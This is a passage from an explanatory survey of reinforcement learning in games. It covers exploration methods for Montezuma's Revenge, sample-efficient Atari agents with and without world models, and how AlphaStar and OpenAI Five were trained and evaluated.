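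Playing Pong well requires moving the paddle to where the ball will arrive. DQN did this by learning which movement to make for each position and direction of the ball. In games like this, where rewards come often and soon, an agent can clearly learn reactive control without simulating possible futures. DQN learned slowly, though. A typical training run of 200 million frames amounts to about 38 days of continuous play.

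Later agents kept the method and improved its parts. *Rainbow* (2017) combined six improvements and reached a median score of 223% of the human reference. Removing either prioritised replay or multi-step learning hurt performance most. Prioritised replay draws transitions more often when the network's estimate was further from the target. Multi-step learning adds up the rewards from several consecutive steps before using the network's estimate, so one update carries a reward back several steps.

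### Why Montezuma's Revenge is hard

These agents failed completely at some games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores 24 rooms of a pyramid, collecting keys and avoiding traps. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes what the player must do to get the first reward: climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a platform, climb down again, walk left, jump over an enemy and climb another ladder to a key. The score doesn't change until the player reaches the key. DQN scored 0 after 200 million frames, compared with a human reference score of 4,753.

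The sequence takes about 70 decisions. If only one of the 18 actions were right at each decision, random play would need around 10⁸⁸ attempts. Many slightly different routes work, so the real odds are far better, but the time needed still grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. According to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018), random play earns a reward about once every half a million steps, which takes roughly nine hours at 15 decisions per second.

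At that rate, a fully random player would find the key about a hundred times in DQN's 200 million frames. DQN found it less often because it soon took mostly the actions it already rated highest. It also learned little from each rare success. With a buffer of a million transitions and a batch of 32 for every four decisions, training draws each transition about eight times before it drops out. A reward that has to move back 70 steps, one at a time, will often not get all the way.

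More training helps. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) note in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that several agents without any special exploration method reliably reach about 2,500 points. Scoring higher took more systematic exploration than random actions.

### Rewards for novelty

One approach is to reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. The agent trains on the game's reward plus a bonus that shrinks as visits to a state accumulate, such as 1/√n, where n counts the visits including the current one. The bonus is then 1 on the first visit, 0.1 on the hundredth and 0.01 on the ten-thousandth. Q-learning or a similar method passes the bonus back to earlier actions as it does points, so the agent learns to prefer actions that lead towards states it has rarely visited.

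Counting fails on raw screens because almost every screen differs from all earlier ones in some detail. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with a pseudo-count. A density model, which estimates how probable each screen is, gives screen x the probability ρ before training on it once and ρ′ immediately afterwards. If the model had been counting, these would be N/n and (N + 1)/(n + 1), where N is the number of times x had appeared among n screens. Solving for N gives

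N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

If seeing a screen once raises the probability the model gives it from 0.01 to 0.02, the pseudo-count is about 1. If the probability rises only to 0.0101, the pseudo-count is about 99, because the model has little left to learn from that screen. According to *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), this works only under certain conditions, one of which is that the model learns more slowly as it gains experience. DQN with the pseudo-count bonus reached 15 rooms, and its best game scored 6,600.

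Burda and colleagues found a simpler way to measure novelty, random network distillation or RND. They create a network with random weights and never train it. It turns any screen into a list of numbers, f(x), which mean nothing. A second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce those numbers on the screens that the agent encounters. The bonus is the predictor's squared error,

bonus = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²,

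which is small for familiar kinds of screen and large for new ones.

The method's predictor receives a screen that the agent has already reached and estimates another network's output for that same screen. It does not predict the future, and because it doesn't receive an action, the agent could not use it to compare the results of going left and going right. The agent does learn how much total bonus tends to follow from a situation, but that is an ordinary value, a single number that doesn't describe what will happen.

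Burda and colleagues also tested a bonus that does involve predicting consequences. They gave the predictor the current screen and the action, and trained it to predict the random network's output for the next screen, keeping everything else the same. The table gives average scores, with PPO, the underlying learning method, for comparison.

| Agent | Montezuma's Revenge | Private Eye | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|---|
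| PPO, no bonus | 2,497 | 105 | 0 |
| PPO, next-screen error as bonus | 400 | 33 | 0 |
| PPO, RND bonus | 8,152 | 8,666 | −3 |
| Human reference | 4,753 | 69,571 | 6,464 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with the next-screen bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The controls were partly random, so near a doorway the agent could not predict whether its next step would change the room, and the prediction error that produced the bonus never went away. This is called the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment in which a curious agent stays in front of a screen of static. It shows that next-state prediction can be a poor guide to what is worth exploring, though it is not evidence about planning, because neither agent used its predictor to choose actions. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) rewards the agent for improving its predictions, which is impossible with static. Its agent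 made progress in Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million.

The RND agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms but rarely finished the level, because finishing requires foresight. The level has four keys and six doors, and every door uses up a key. The last two doors stand in a row, so the player has to leave two easier doors shut, and give up the points for opening them, to have keys left at the end. A person who knows the map can work this out in advance. Burda and colleagues write that such coordinated decisions over long periods are beyond their method, which only occasionally finds the right plan by chance. A reward for novelty leads the agent to new places, but gives it little reason to give up a reward now for something it has never experienced.

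### Agent57

*Never Give Up* (2020), an agent from DeepMind, combined RND with a second measure of novelty. The agent starts every game with an empty memory, stores a summary of each screen, and receives a larger bonus for screens unlike those in memory. The bonus resets with each new game, so the agent keeps travelling through rooms it already knows well. It also used the design of R2D2, an earlier agent whose network has a memory of recent play and learns from many copies of the game at once.

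The drawback was a loss of generality. *Never Give Up* did well on hard-exploration games but played Surround, a simple game that R2D2 had mastered, about as badly as a random player. The agent that fixed this was the first to beat the human reference on all 57 games in the usual set. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, made three main changes:

- **Separate networks** estimate future points and future novelty. A single network had trouble when the two differed greatly in size.
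- **A meta-controller** chooses one of 32 policies at the start of each game. The policies differ in how much weight they give to novelty and in their discount factor, and the meta-controller favours those that have recently scored well.
- **Longer sequences** of play, 160 steps instead of 80, go into each update of the network's memory.

Success in Skiing depended on the discount factor γ, because the agent learns only at the end of the run how many gates it missed. With γ = 0.99, a penalty 1,000 decisions away (a little over a minute) counts for 0.004% of its size, compared with 90% when γ = 0.9999. R2D2 could also beat the human reference in Skiing with the higher value, but using that value in every game made learning unstable in some of the others.

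Agent57 needed 5 billion frames per game, or more than two and a half years of play, to pass the human benchmark on 51 games. Skiing took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes a successor, MEME, that reached the same milestone with about a two-hundredth of the experience.

MuZero, which learns a model and searches with it, had a higher average score than Agent57 but passed the human reference on only 51 games. In Venture, another hard-exploration game, it did no better than random play. Search can compare the futures that a learned model represents, but an agent that never reaches the treasure has no experience from which the model could learn about it.

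### Go-Explore

A novelty bonus fades as the agent explores. An agent that finds two promising corridors may use up the bonus at both entrances while exploring only one, and then have no reason to go back to the other. It may also fail to reach a distant room again because it keeps taking random actions on the way. *Go-Explore* (2019) introduced a method that avoids both problems, and *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) developed it further.

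Go-Explore keeps an archive of situations it has reached, together with the best route to each. It then repeats a cycle:

1. Choose a situation from the archive, with a preference for promising ones.
2. Return to it without exploring on the way.
3. Explore from there, in the simplest version with 100 random actions, each usually a repeat of the one before.
4. Add any new situations to the archive, and replace old routes with better ones.

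To keep the archive small, the program shrinks each screen to a coarse picture and treats screens with the same coarse picture as one situation. In the simplest version, the return step restores a saved state of the simulator. This produces a fixed list of actions that is reliable only if the game has no randomness. A second phase therefore trains a network on the best routes, with randomness added. Training starts near the end of a route and moves the starting point earlier as the network learns to finish from there.

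Restoring saved states gives the program an ability that no player has during a real game. Whether this counts as foresight during training is a separate question, but Go-Explore does not depend on restoring states. Ecoffet and colleagues also trained a version that returns to the chosen situation by playing, using a network that receives the next point on the route as a goal. That version used hand-written code to read the room, position and keys from the screen.

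Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, drop the archive and run many copies of the game at once, each mostly repeating random actions for 3 to 20 steps. When a copy loses a life, the program resets it to the state of the copy with the most points. RND error, a measure of novelty, breaks ties, which are common because points are rare. Exploration failed when Mhammedi and Cohan removed this novelty signal, so resets and random actions weren't enough by themselves. A second phase then trains a network on the best routes, as in Go-Explore.

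| Method | Resets in training | Game-specific code | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go-Explore | Yes | No | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore | Yes | Yes | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Go-Explore, walking back | No | Yes | 97,728 | 20,093 |
| Mhammedi and Cohan | Yes | No | 196,312 | 101,972 |

All the scores in this table come from finished networks playing without a simulator. The program directed the exploration that produced them based on where it had already been, and never estimated what an action would lead to before trying it. Sparse rewards therefore create a need for directed exploration, but look-ahead is only one possible way to provide it.

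### Learning longer actions

Both methods that use resets need a simulator, and Agent57 needed years of play. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) describes Wayfarer, a model-free agent trained without either. Wayfarer, released in October, plays one copy of the game for 200 million frames.

Wayfarer makes exploration easier by learning skills, known as options, that last for several decisions. One of its networks finds features of the screen that change slowly as the agent moves, such as which region of the map it is in. For each of five features, the agent trains one skill to increase it and another to decrease it. The main network chooses among the 18 joystick actions and the 10 skills by their action-values. A few skills in a row can reach the first key in Montezuma's Revenge, so random choices are much more likely to find it, and the reward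 propagates back through fewer decisions. Wayfarer tends to use skills in rooms it has just discovered and single actions in familiar ones.

Lintunen and Machado compared it with earlier agents on ten difficult games. DreamerV3 is a model-based agent that trains on experience imagined by its world model. The table shows median scores in six of the games.

| Game | Random | Human | DQN | Rainbow | DreamerV3 | Wayfarer |
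|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,753 | 0 | 0 | 2,524 | 5,108 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 122 | 100 | 39,990 | 40,468 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,188 | 31 | 0 | 0 | 1,625 |
| Solaris | 1,236 | 12,327 | 1,734 | 2,111 | 5,859 | 1,870 |
| Pitfall | −229 | 6,464 | −86 | 0 | −0.1 | −2.5 |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,337 | −17,934 | −14,734 | −29,924 | −29,730 |

Across all ten games, Wayfarer and DreamerV3 performed about equally well, and each was clearly better in some of them. Having a world model did not determine which agent did better. Neither agent scored in Pitfall, and both did far worse than random play in Skiing, where the reward comes only at the end. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) still describes assigning credit to actions as hard when the reward comes much later.

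### How good a test is Atari?

The original console has no source of randomness, so the same starting state and actions always produce the same game. An agent could therefore score well by memorising a list of actions, and its score would not be evidence that it can pursue a goal. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, proposed sticky actions as a remedy. At each step, the game has some chance, usually 25%, of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. A memorised list soon fails under these conditions, so the agent has to respond to what is on the screen.

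This affects Agent57's record because, as Ecoffet and colleagues point out, Badia and colleagues tested it under mostly deterministic conditions. The scores in the tables above, however, all come from tests with sticky actions, so memorised sequences can't explain them. The same is true of the figures that Mhammedi and Cohan quote for MEME, 9,429 in Montezuma's Revenge and 7,821 in Pitfall, both above the human reference.

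The human reference is also low. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) applied the usual formula to human world records and got a median of about 4,400%, compared with 1,933% for Agent57. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) likewise argues that agents that beat the reference are still far from superhuman. This makes the scores look less impressive, though it matters less for the question of foresight, since an agent can pursue a goal competently without holding the record. The world record for Montezuma's Revenge is 1.2 million points, about 250 times the human reference. Mhammedi and Cohan's average of 196,312 is 41 times the reference and about a sixth of the record.

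## How much experience agents need with and without a model

DQN practised each Atari game for the equivalent of 38 days, while the professional tester behind the human reference scores had about two hours. This difference suggests a more modest claim for world models, that an agent can perhaps become skilled without predicting the consequences of its actions, but only after an enormous number of mistakes. LeCun makes the same point with his example of the car on a bend. Atari is again a good test, because researchers have spent years trying to train the best agents they can on two hours of play, with and without world models.

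### What a model can add

A model-free agent learns mainly from rewards, which are rare in many games. A world model can learn from every step, because every step shows what followed an action. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) points out that the reward is a single number, while the next state gives the model at least a few hundred numbers to match. A model that has learned how the ball bounces in Pong may also predict bounces in positions the agent has never seen.

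An agent can use its model during training, as in Dyna, a method Richard Sutton introduced in 1990. After each real step, the agent learns from what happened and updates its model. It then picks states it has visited before, uses the model to predict what various actions would lead to, and learns from the predictions as if they were real. A replay buffer also reuses experience, but it contains only the actions the agent took.

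An agent can also search with its model before each move and then train its network on the results, as AlphaGo Zero did using the rules of Go as its model.

According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), model-based methods can often learn from as few samples as is theoretically possible, but they need more memory and computation. The textbook *Learning to Play* also describes them as often more sample-efficient if the model's predictions are good.

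### How small errors grow

To predict several steps ahead, a model has to take its own last prediction as input. Its errors therefore compound. As *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) explains, each new prediction adds an error of its own and also inherits the earlier ones. Suppose that the model adds an error of at most ε at each step, and that each step multiplies any existing error by at most L. After H steps, the error is at most

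ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) = ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1),

or simply εH if L is 1. If a model of Pong misplaces the ball by up to 0.1 pixels per step, the largest possible errors in pixels are:

| Steps ahead | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| 15 | 0.79 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 5 | 116 |

When L is 0.9, old errors fade and the total error stays below 1 pixel. When L is 1.1, the bound after 50 steps exceeds the 84-pixel width of the image DQN receives. Real errors may partly cancel, but even an error of a few pixels can determine whether the paddle hits the ball.

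Planning can make this worse, because an agent that plans in a flawed model may exploit the flaws, for example by choosing a route where the model wrongly predicts points (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a common remedy, which is to simulate only a few steps at a time, starting from states the agent has visited. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) instead runs the model for longer and stops when the model's uncertainty passes a threshold.

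### Two hours of Atari

The standard test of learning from little experience is Atari 100k, which Kaiser and colleagues introduced in 2019. An agent gets 100,000 steps in each of 26 games. Each step lasts four frames, so at 60 frames a second the agent plays each game for 111 minutes. The benchmark leaves out most of the games that require difficult exploration, including Montezuma's Revenge.

Scores are again human-normalised, but one very high score can distort the mean over the games. The agent EfficientZero scored 1,432% in Breakout, which alone added 55 percentage points to its mean. The median avoids this problem but depends on only the one or two games in the middle. Many researchers therefore prefer the interquartile mean (IQM), which pools the runs from all games and averages the middle half.

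Kaiser and colleagues' agent, SimPLe, learned to predict a game's video from recent screens and the agent's actions. It then trained a policy inside the predicted game and played without search. Across the Atari games tested, its mean human-normalized score was 44.3% and its median was 14.4%.

Van Hasselt and colleagues replied the same year with data-efficient Rainbow (DER), a version of the model-free agent Rainbow with different settings, including one learning update per step instead of one every four. Without a world model or search, DER reached a mean of 35.0%, a median of 18.9% and an IQM of 18.3%. Its median was higher than SimPLe's, which suggests that SimPLe's earlier advantage came partly from comparing it with model-free agents whose settings were meant for far more data.

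SPR (self-predictive representations) adds a prediction task to Rainbow. One part of the network turns each screen into a list of numbers, and another part learns to predict the lists for later screens from the current list and the actions taken. The predictions give the network more to learn from, but SPR does not use them to choose actions or generate experience. It reached a mean of 61.6%, a median of 39.6% and an IQM of 33.7%.

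### MuZero and EfficientZero

DeepMind's MuZero adapts AlphaZero to games whose rules aren't built into the program. One network turns the recent screens into a hidden state. A second predicts the reward and the next hidden state from the current hidden state and an action. A third gives move probabilities and a value for each hidden state. MuZero then runs Monte Carlo tree search almost as AlphaZero does, using the learned predictions in place of the rules.

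MuZero learns to predict the rewards it receives, the search's visit counts, and value targets calculated from later rewards. Its hidden states need not contain enough information to redraw the screen, so the model can leave out scenery that does not affect play. With little data, however, this training gives the model few signals to learn from. When Ye and colleagues ran MuZero on Atari 100k, it reached a mean of 56.2% and a median of 22.7%, both below SPR's scores.

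EfficientZero keeps MuZero's model and search and adds a loss much like SPR's. This loss pulls each predicted hidden state towards the one the network computes from the actual next screen. EfficientZero also predicts the total reward over several steps. In Pong, for example, it is hard to predict exactly when a motionless player will lose the point, but easy to predict that it will happen soon. EfficientZero also runs new searches on old experience so that its value targets reflect its current policy.

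EfficientZero was the first agent to score above 100% on both measures, with a mean of 194.3% and a median of 109.0%. Removing the added loss lowered its scores the most, to a mean of 88.1% and a median of 34.0%, even though the agent still had a model and still searched. Ye and colleagues also trained a decoder to redraw screens from the predicted states, and it produced recognisable pictures only when they had trained the model with this loss.

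### DreamerV3

DreamerV3 (Hafner and colleagues, 2023) also learns a model of hidden states, but during play its policy picks each action directly, without search. In training, it imagines 15 steps ahead from states in its stored experience, and the policy and a value network learn from these imagined sequences. On Atari 100k, its mean score was 112%, and its median and IQM were both about 49%. Wang, Liu and colleagues suggest in *EfficientZero V2* (2024) that 15 steps may be too many because errors build up.

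DreamerV3's best-known result is in Minecraft, where finding a diamond requires a chain of eleven earlier items, from logs to an iron pickaxe. DreamerV3 was the first agent to collect diamonds without human demonstrations or a hand-made sequence of easier tasks, but training took 100 million steps. That is a thousand times the Atari 100k budget and about 58 days of play at 20 steps per second. The environment also let the agent break blocks faster than in the normal game.

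### BBF

For about two years, EfficientZero seemed to show that learning this quickly required a model and search. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) then matched it with BBF, a descendant of SPR that does not plan. BBF uses a much larger network and makes eight learning updates per step. To keep the network from overfitting to its early experience, BBF regularly resets the last layers to random weights and moves the earlier layers halfway towards random weights.

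After each reset, BBF also raises its discount factor from 0.97 to 0.997, which gives later rewards more weight, and reduces the number of real rewards in each target from ten to three. Using more real rewards helps the network learn quickly at first, while using fewer makes the targets more accurate later.

BBF reached a mean of 224.7%, a median of 91.7% and an IQM of 104.5%. EfficientZero's IQM was 102.0%, based on only three runs per game, so the two are roughly tied. EfficientZero beat the human reference in 14 games, and BBF beat it in 12.

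### The leaders in 2026

EfficientZero V2, published in 2024, still appears to have the highest mean and median. It uses a more efficient search that samples a set of actions and concentrates on the most promising ones, and it also uses the search to recalculate the values of old experience. Wang and colleagues report a mean of 242.8% and a median of 128.6%, although the individual game scores they list give about 268% and 123%. They don't report an IQM, but averaging the middle 14 of the 26 game scores gives about 131%, compared with 114% for BBF by the same method.

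Simulus, a world-model agent that doesn't search when acting, has an IQM of 99% (*Uncovering Untapped Potential in Sample-Efficient World Model Agents*, 2025). It rewards exploration that reduces its model's uncertainty and trains the model more often on selected experience.

The highest model-free IQM here, 107.0%, comes from *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Their agent averages the value estimates of several networks and resets a layer when a few of its weights grow unusually large. It also corrects a feedback loop in which an action that has just earned a reward is also overvalued in the next state.

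| Agent | Year | World model | Search when acting | Mean | Median | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 2019 | Yes | No | 44.3% | 14.4% | |
| DER | 2019 | No | No | 35.0% | 18.9% | 18.3% |
| SPR | 2020 | Extra loss only | No | 61.6% | 39.6% | 33.7% |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | Yes | Yes | 194.3% | 109.0% | 102.0% |
| DreamerV3 | 2023 | Yes | No | 112.0% | 49.0% | 49.0% |
| BBF | 2023 | Extra loss only | No | 224.7% | 91.7% | 104.5% |
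| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | Yes | Yes | 242.8% | 128.6% | |
| Simulus | 2025 | Yes | No | | | 99% |
| Chen and colleagues | 2026 | No | No | 179.9% | 104.5% | 107.0% |

Model-based agents therefore do not always need less experience, contrary to the common claim. An agent with a model and search has the best mean and median scores, but BBF and the agent from Chen and colleagues have a higher IQM than any world-model agent that acts without search.

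### Does BBF have a world model?

During training, BBF learns to predict its next internal state from the current one and an action, an extra task it keeps from SPR. This predictor fits LeCun's definition of a world model. Schwarzer and colleagues found that BBF performed substantially worse without the task, and they call the task's loss strikingly similar to EfficientZero's.

BBF does not use its predictions to judge actions. Its value targets come from real game screens, it never trains on imagined experience, and it does not use the predictor during play. Learning to predict the next state helps because features that are good for this also turn out to be good for estimating values. BBF is therefore a sound counterexample to the claim that fast learning requires planning or imagined experience, but its results are evidence that learning to predict helps.

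Chen and colleagues' agent is a clearer case, because the training algorithm they describe contains no world model and no self-predictive task. Its interquartile mean score is only 2.5 points above BBF's, and they don't compare it with either version of EfficientZero. Still, if the result holds up, an agent can learn Atari games from two hours of play without predicting the next state.

### Replay, computation and tuning

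These agents differ in how many times they train on each transition, as well as in whether they have a model. BBF makes eight updates per step, each on 32 stored transitions, so it uses each transition about 256 times on average, compared with about eight for DQN. EfficientZero makes 1.2 updates per step, each on 256 transitions, so it uses each one about 307 times. Much of the progress since DQN may therefore come from training more on the same experience, which an agent can do with or without a model.

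The agents also differ in how much computation they use. EfficientZero trains for about 8.5 hours per game on four GPUs and 512 processor cores, while BBF takes 10 hours on one processor and half a GPU. Training time also varies widely among world models. *JEDI* (Lim, Shah and colleagues, 2026) lists 12 hours for DreamerV3 and 98 for DIAMOND, which predicts full images, though on different GPUs.

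Model-free agents can also use more computation to learn more from the same amount of experience. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, trained five copies of BBF together and averaged their value estimates. With two updates per step, this raised the IQM from 84% to 96% but took about eight times as much computation. Making a single BBF network about five times larger took even more computation and lowered the IQM to 72%.

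Repeated tuning on the same 26 games could also inflate scores. Schwarzer and colleagues tested this by running BBF on 29 other Atari games with sticky actions. BBF roughly matched DQN trained on 500 times as much data, as it had on the original games, so its data efficiency doesn't seem to come from tuning to the benchmark.

A more controlled comparison keeps the agent the same and changes only the source of its training sequences. *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* (2024) did this for methods that add up several steps of reward before relying on a value estimate. Generating those steps with a learned model gave almost the same sample efficiency as using recorded ones, but training took up to 15 times as long. More accurate models brought only marginal gains, so compounding model error was not the main limit in those tasks.

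Agents with a model do better in some comparisons that allow more experience. After 2.5 million Atari steps, *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) reports a mean of 374% for DreamerV3, 254% for the paper's own model-free agent and 108% for Rainbow, but the comparison leaves out BBF. In Craftax-classic, a two-dimensional survival game that requires exploration and long-term reasoning, *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* reports that a model-based agent earned 69.7% of the maximum reward after a million steps, compared with 53.2% for DreamerV3 and 65.0% for human players.

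## AlphaStar and OpenAI Five

In most Atari games, the reward for an action comes within seconds, and many model-free agents failed at the games that need longer plans. StarCraft II and Dota 2 seem to require long-term planning throughout. In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy all of each other's buildings. In Dota 2, two teams of five players, each controlling one hero, fight to destroy a large building in the enemy's base.

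Both games hide the parts of the map that a player's side can't see, so players have to infer what the enemy is preparing. They also require many decisions. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) count about 20,000 per game for their program, compared with about 80 moves in chess. Many good decisions put a player at a disadvantage at first and help only minutes later. A StarCraft player who spends early resources on extra workers will be richer in the end, but has a smaller army for a while and may lose to a quick attack.

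In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar and OpenAI's OpenAI Five reached professional level in these games without search or a world model during play. No search program supplied their training data either, so a defender of the premise cannot credit their skill to a planner like Stockfish. (Both systems did train on an enormous number of simulated games, and whether that can substitute for foresight is a separate question.)

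### How AlphaStar chooses an action

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes a network that receives a list of up to 512 units and buildings, a coarse map, and figures such as the player's resources. Its core is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that carries an internal state from one step to the next. This lets the agent respond to an enemy building it saw a minute ago but can no longer see. The network outputs probabilities for each part of an action: what to do, which units should do it, where, and how long to wait before observing the game again. There are about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step.

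A separate value estimate, which predicts who will win, helps train AlphaStar, but the finished agent can play without it.

The network first learned by imitation, training to predict human actions in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, and then in 16,000 games won by much stronger players. After that it learned by reinforcement, with a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing in between.

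The human games solved an exploration problem. An agent that has learned to fight well with ground units will use aircraft badly at first and lose more often, so training pushes it back to ground units before it learns to use aircraft well. Vinyals and colleagues kept the agent trying such alternatives by penalising it for drifting far from the imitation policy, and by sometimes rewarding it for following the build order of a human game.

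### Why plain self-play goes in circles

An agent that trains only against its latest version can keep learning to beat that version without getting better overall. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always picks rock would learn to pick paper, then scissors, then rock again. StarCraft has similar cycles. Roughly, an early attack beats a player who invests in workers, a solid defence beats the early attack, and investing in workers beats a player who spent too much on defence.

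One remedy, called fictitious self-play, is to train against all past versions. If those are split equally between rock, paper and scissors, no choice does better than another, and the pressure to switch disappears. But most of the games are then against old versions that the agent already beats. AlphaStar's training therefore picks opponents with a probability proportional to

(1 − x)^p,

where x is the agent's win rate against that opponent and p sets how strongly to favour difficult ones. With p = 2 and three opponents that the agent beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, it plays them in 1%, 28% and 71% of these games.

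Vinyals and colleagues built a league around this rule. Its main agents, one for each of the game's three races, are the players DeepMind wanted to make strong. They train against themselves and past members of the league. Main exploiters train only to beat the current main agents, exposing weaknesses that the main agents then have to fix. League exploiters train to find strategies that beat the whole league. Both kinds of exploiter restart from the imitation policy from time to time, which keeps their strategies varied. Twelve agents trained for 44 days, and the league saved almost 900 players in that time.

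Vinyals and colleagues counted rock-paper-scissors cycles among the saved players, in which each of three players won at least 70% of games against the next. About 3 million cycles involved an exploiter, while only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents.

### AlphaStar's results

AlphaStar played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official server, where a rating called MMR works much like Elo.

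| Race | Imitation only | Final agent |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 3,607 | 6,275 |
| Terran | 3,947 | 6,048 |
| Zerg | 3,544 | 5,835 |

Trained by imitation alone, AlphaStar was rated above 84% of ranked players on average. The final agents were rated above 99.8% and reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races. That is professional level, though not clearly superhuman. Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional who advised the project, had a rating of 6,336. By the rating formula, the Protoss agent would win about 46% of games against a player with that rating, and the Zerg agent about 19%. The final evaluation also covered only 30 games per race.

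Vinyals and colleagues ran smaller versions of the training on one map with one race to find out which parts mattered. The agents' ratings are below, on a scale where a bot that never acts scores 0.

| Use of human games | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for drifting | 1,400 |
| The same, with human build orders | 1,540 |

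Without human games, reinforcement learning produced an agent barely better than one that does nothing. Adding main exploiters to the best version raised its rating to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Plain self-play reached 1,519, nearly as high as the best version without exploiters, but it forgot more. Its win rate against its toughest past version averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for the methods that kept playing old opponents.

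During training, AlphaStar's value estimate also used information that players don't have, since it took in the opponent's hidden units as well as the agent's own view. When Vinyals and colleagues removed the opponent's view from the value estimate, the agent's average win rate against fixed opponents fell from 82% to 22%.

### How OpenAI Five learned

OpenAI Five is also built around an LSTM. Five copies of one network each control a hero, and each copy keeps its own memory. The network receives about 16,000 numbers describing what its team can see, and acts 7.5 times a second.

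OpenAI Five learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which favours actions that turned out better than the value estimate predicted. PPO was also used to train the chess network BT4 further. It stops changing an action's probability once the change reaches about 20%, so that one batch of games can't distort the policy. The network played against its latest version in 80% of games and older versions in the rest, again to avoid cycles.

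Wins are too rare to teach much at first, so Berner and colleagues used reward shaping, which means adding smaller rewards for events that usually help. Winning was worth 5, losing a hero −1 and each unit of gold 0.006. They subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's, since whatever helps one side hurts the other. A setting called team spirit, τ, controlled how far the heroes shared their rewards:

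reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average.

If one hero earns a reward of 1 and the others earn nothing, τ = 0.3 gives that hero 0.76 and each teammate 0.06, while τ = 1 gives everyone 0.2. A low τ helped at the start because it made each hero's rewards easier to link to its own actions. Berner and colleagues later raised τ to 1.

In a small experiment without reward shaping, the agent received rewards only for winning and losing. It learned much more slowly but still came to beat a scripted bot consistently.

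### Turning the discount factor into minutes

How far ahead a reward can influence the agent depends on the discount factor γ. Berner and colleagues convert it into a time horizon,

H = T / (1 − γ),

where T is the time between decisions, 0.133 seconds. A reward at the horizon counts for about 37% of its size.

| γ | Horizon | Weight of a reward one minute away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99, common in Atari | 13 seconds | 1% |
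| 0.9993 | about 3 minutes | 73% |
| 0.99984, at the end of training | 14 minutes | 93% |

Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent with a three-minute horizon and continued its training with longer horizons. The agent improved as the horizon lengthened, with diminishing returns, up to the longest they tried (6 to 12 minutes).

Each training update traced the network's memory back through only 16 decisions, or 2.1 seconds of play. The agent could still learn from consequences that came minutes later because the value estimate passed credit backward in small steps, as in the Pong example.

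OpenAI Five trained for 180 days, processing batches of about two million timesteps every two seconds, or roughly 365 years of play per day.

### The matches

In August 2018 OpenAI Five lost both its games at The International, the main Dota 2 tournament. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. OpenAI then opened it to the public for four days in an event called the Arena, where it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. That figure includes as wins 3,140 games that opponents abandoned, and without them the win rate was 99.0%.

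One part of the match against OG did use search. Before a Dota 2 game, the teams take turns picking heroes. A program chose each of OpenAI Five's heroes by minimax, using the network's win estimates for all 4.9 million possible line-ups. It assumed that the opponents would always make their best pick. Once the game started, the network chose its actions without search.

### Were the contests fair?

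Winning by acting faster than an opponent is little evidence of good strategy. This objection applies most strongly to an early version of AlphaStar, which won all ten of its games against two professionals in December 2018. That version did not have to move a camera around the map and had looser speed limits than later versions. A subsequent prototype that did have to move the camera lost to one of the same players.

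Vinyals and colleagues tightened the rules for the ladder games. The agent had to use a camera, could take at most 22 actions in five seconds, and acted about 110 milliseconds after receiving an observation. DeepMind (2019) says it played on the same maps and under the same conditions as people. Wünsch, also a co-author of the paper, judged its control "excellent and precise" but not superhuman. On average it acted less often than its opponents, though such counts are hard to compare because a program never misclicks. Better evidence is that AlphaStar got worse when its speed limit was loosened in an experiment, possibly because it then spent its training refining small fights.

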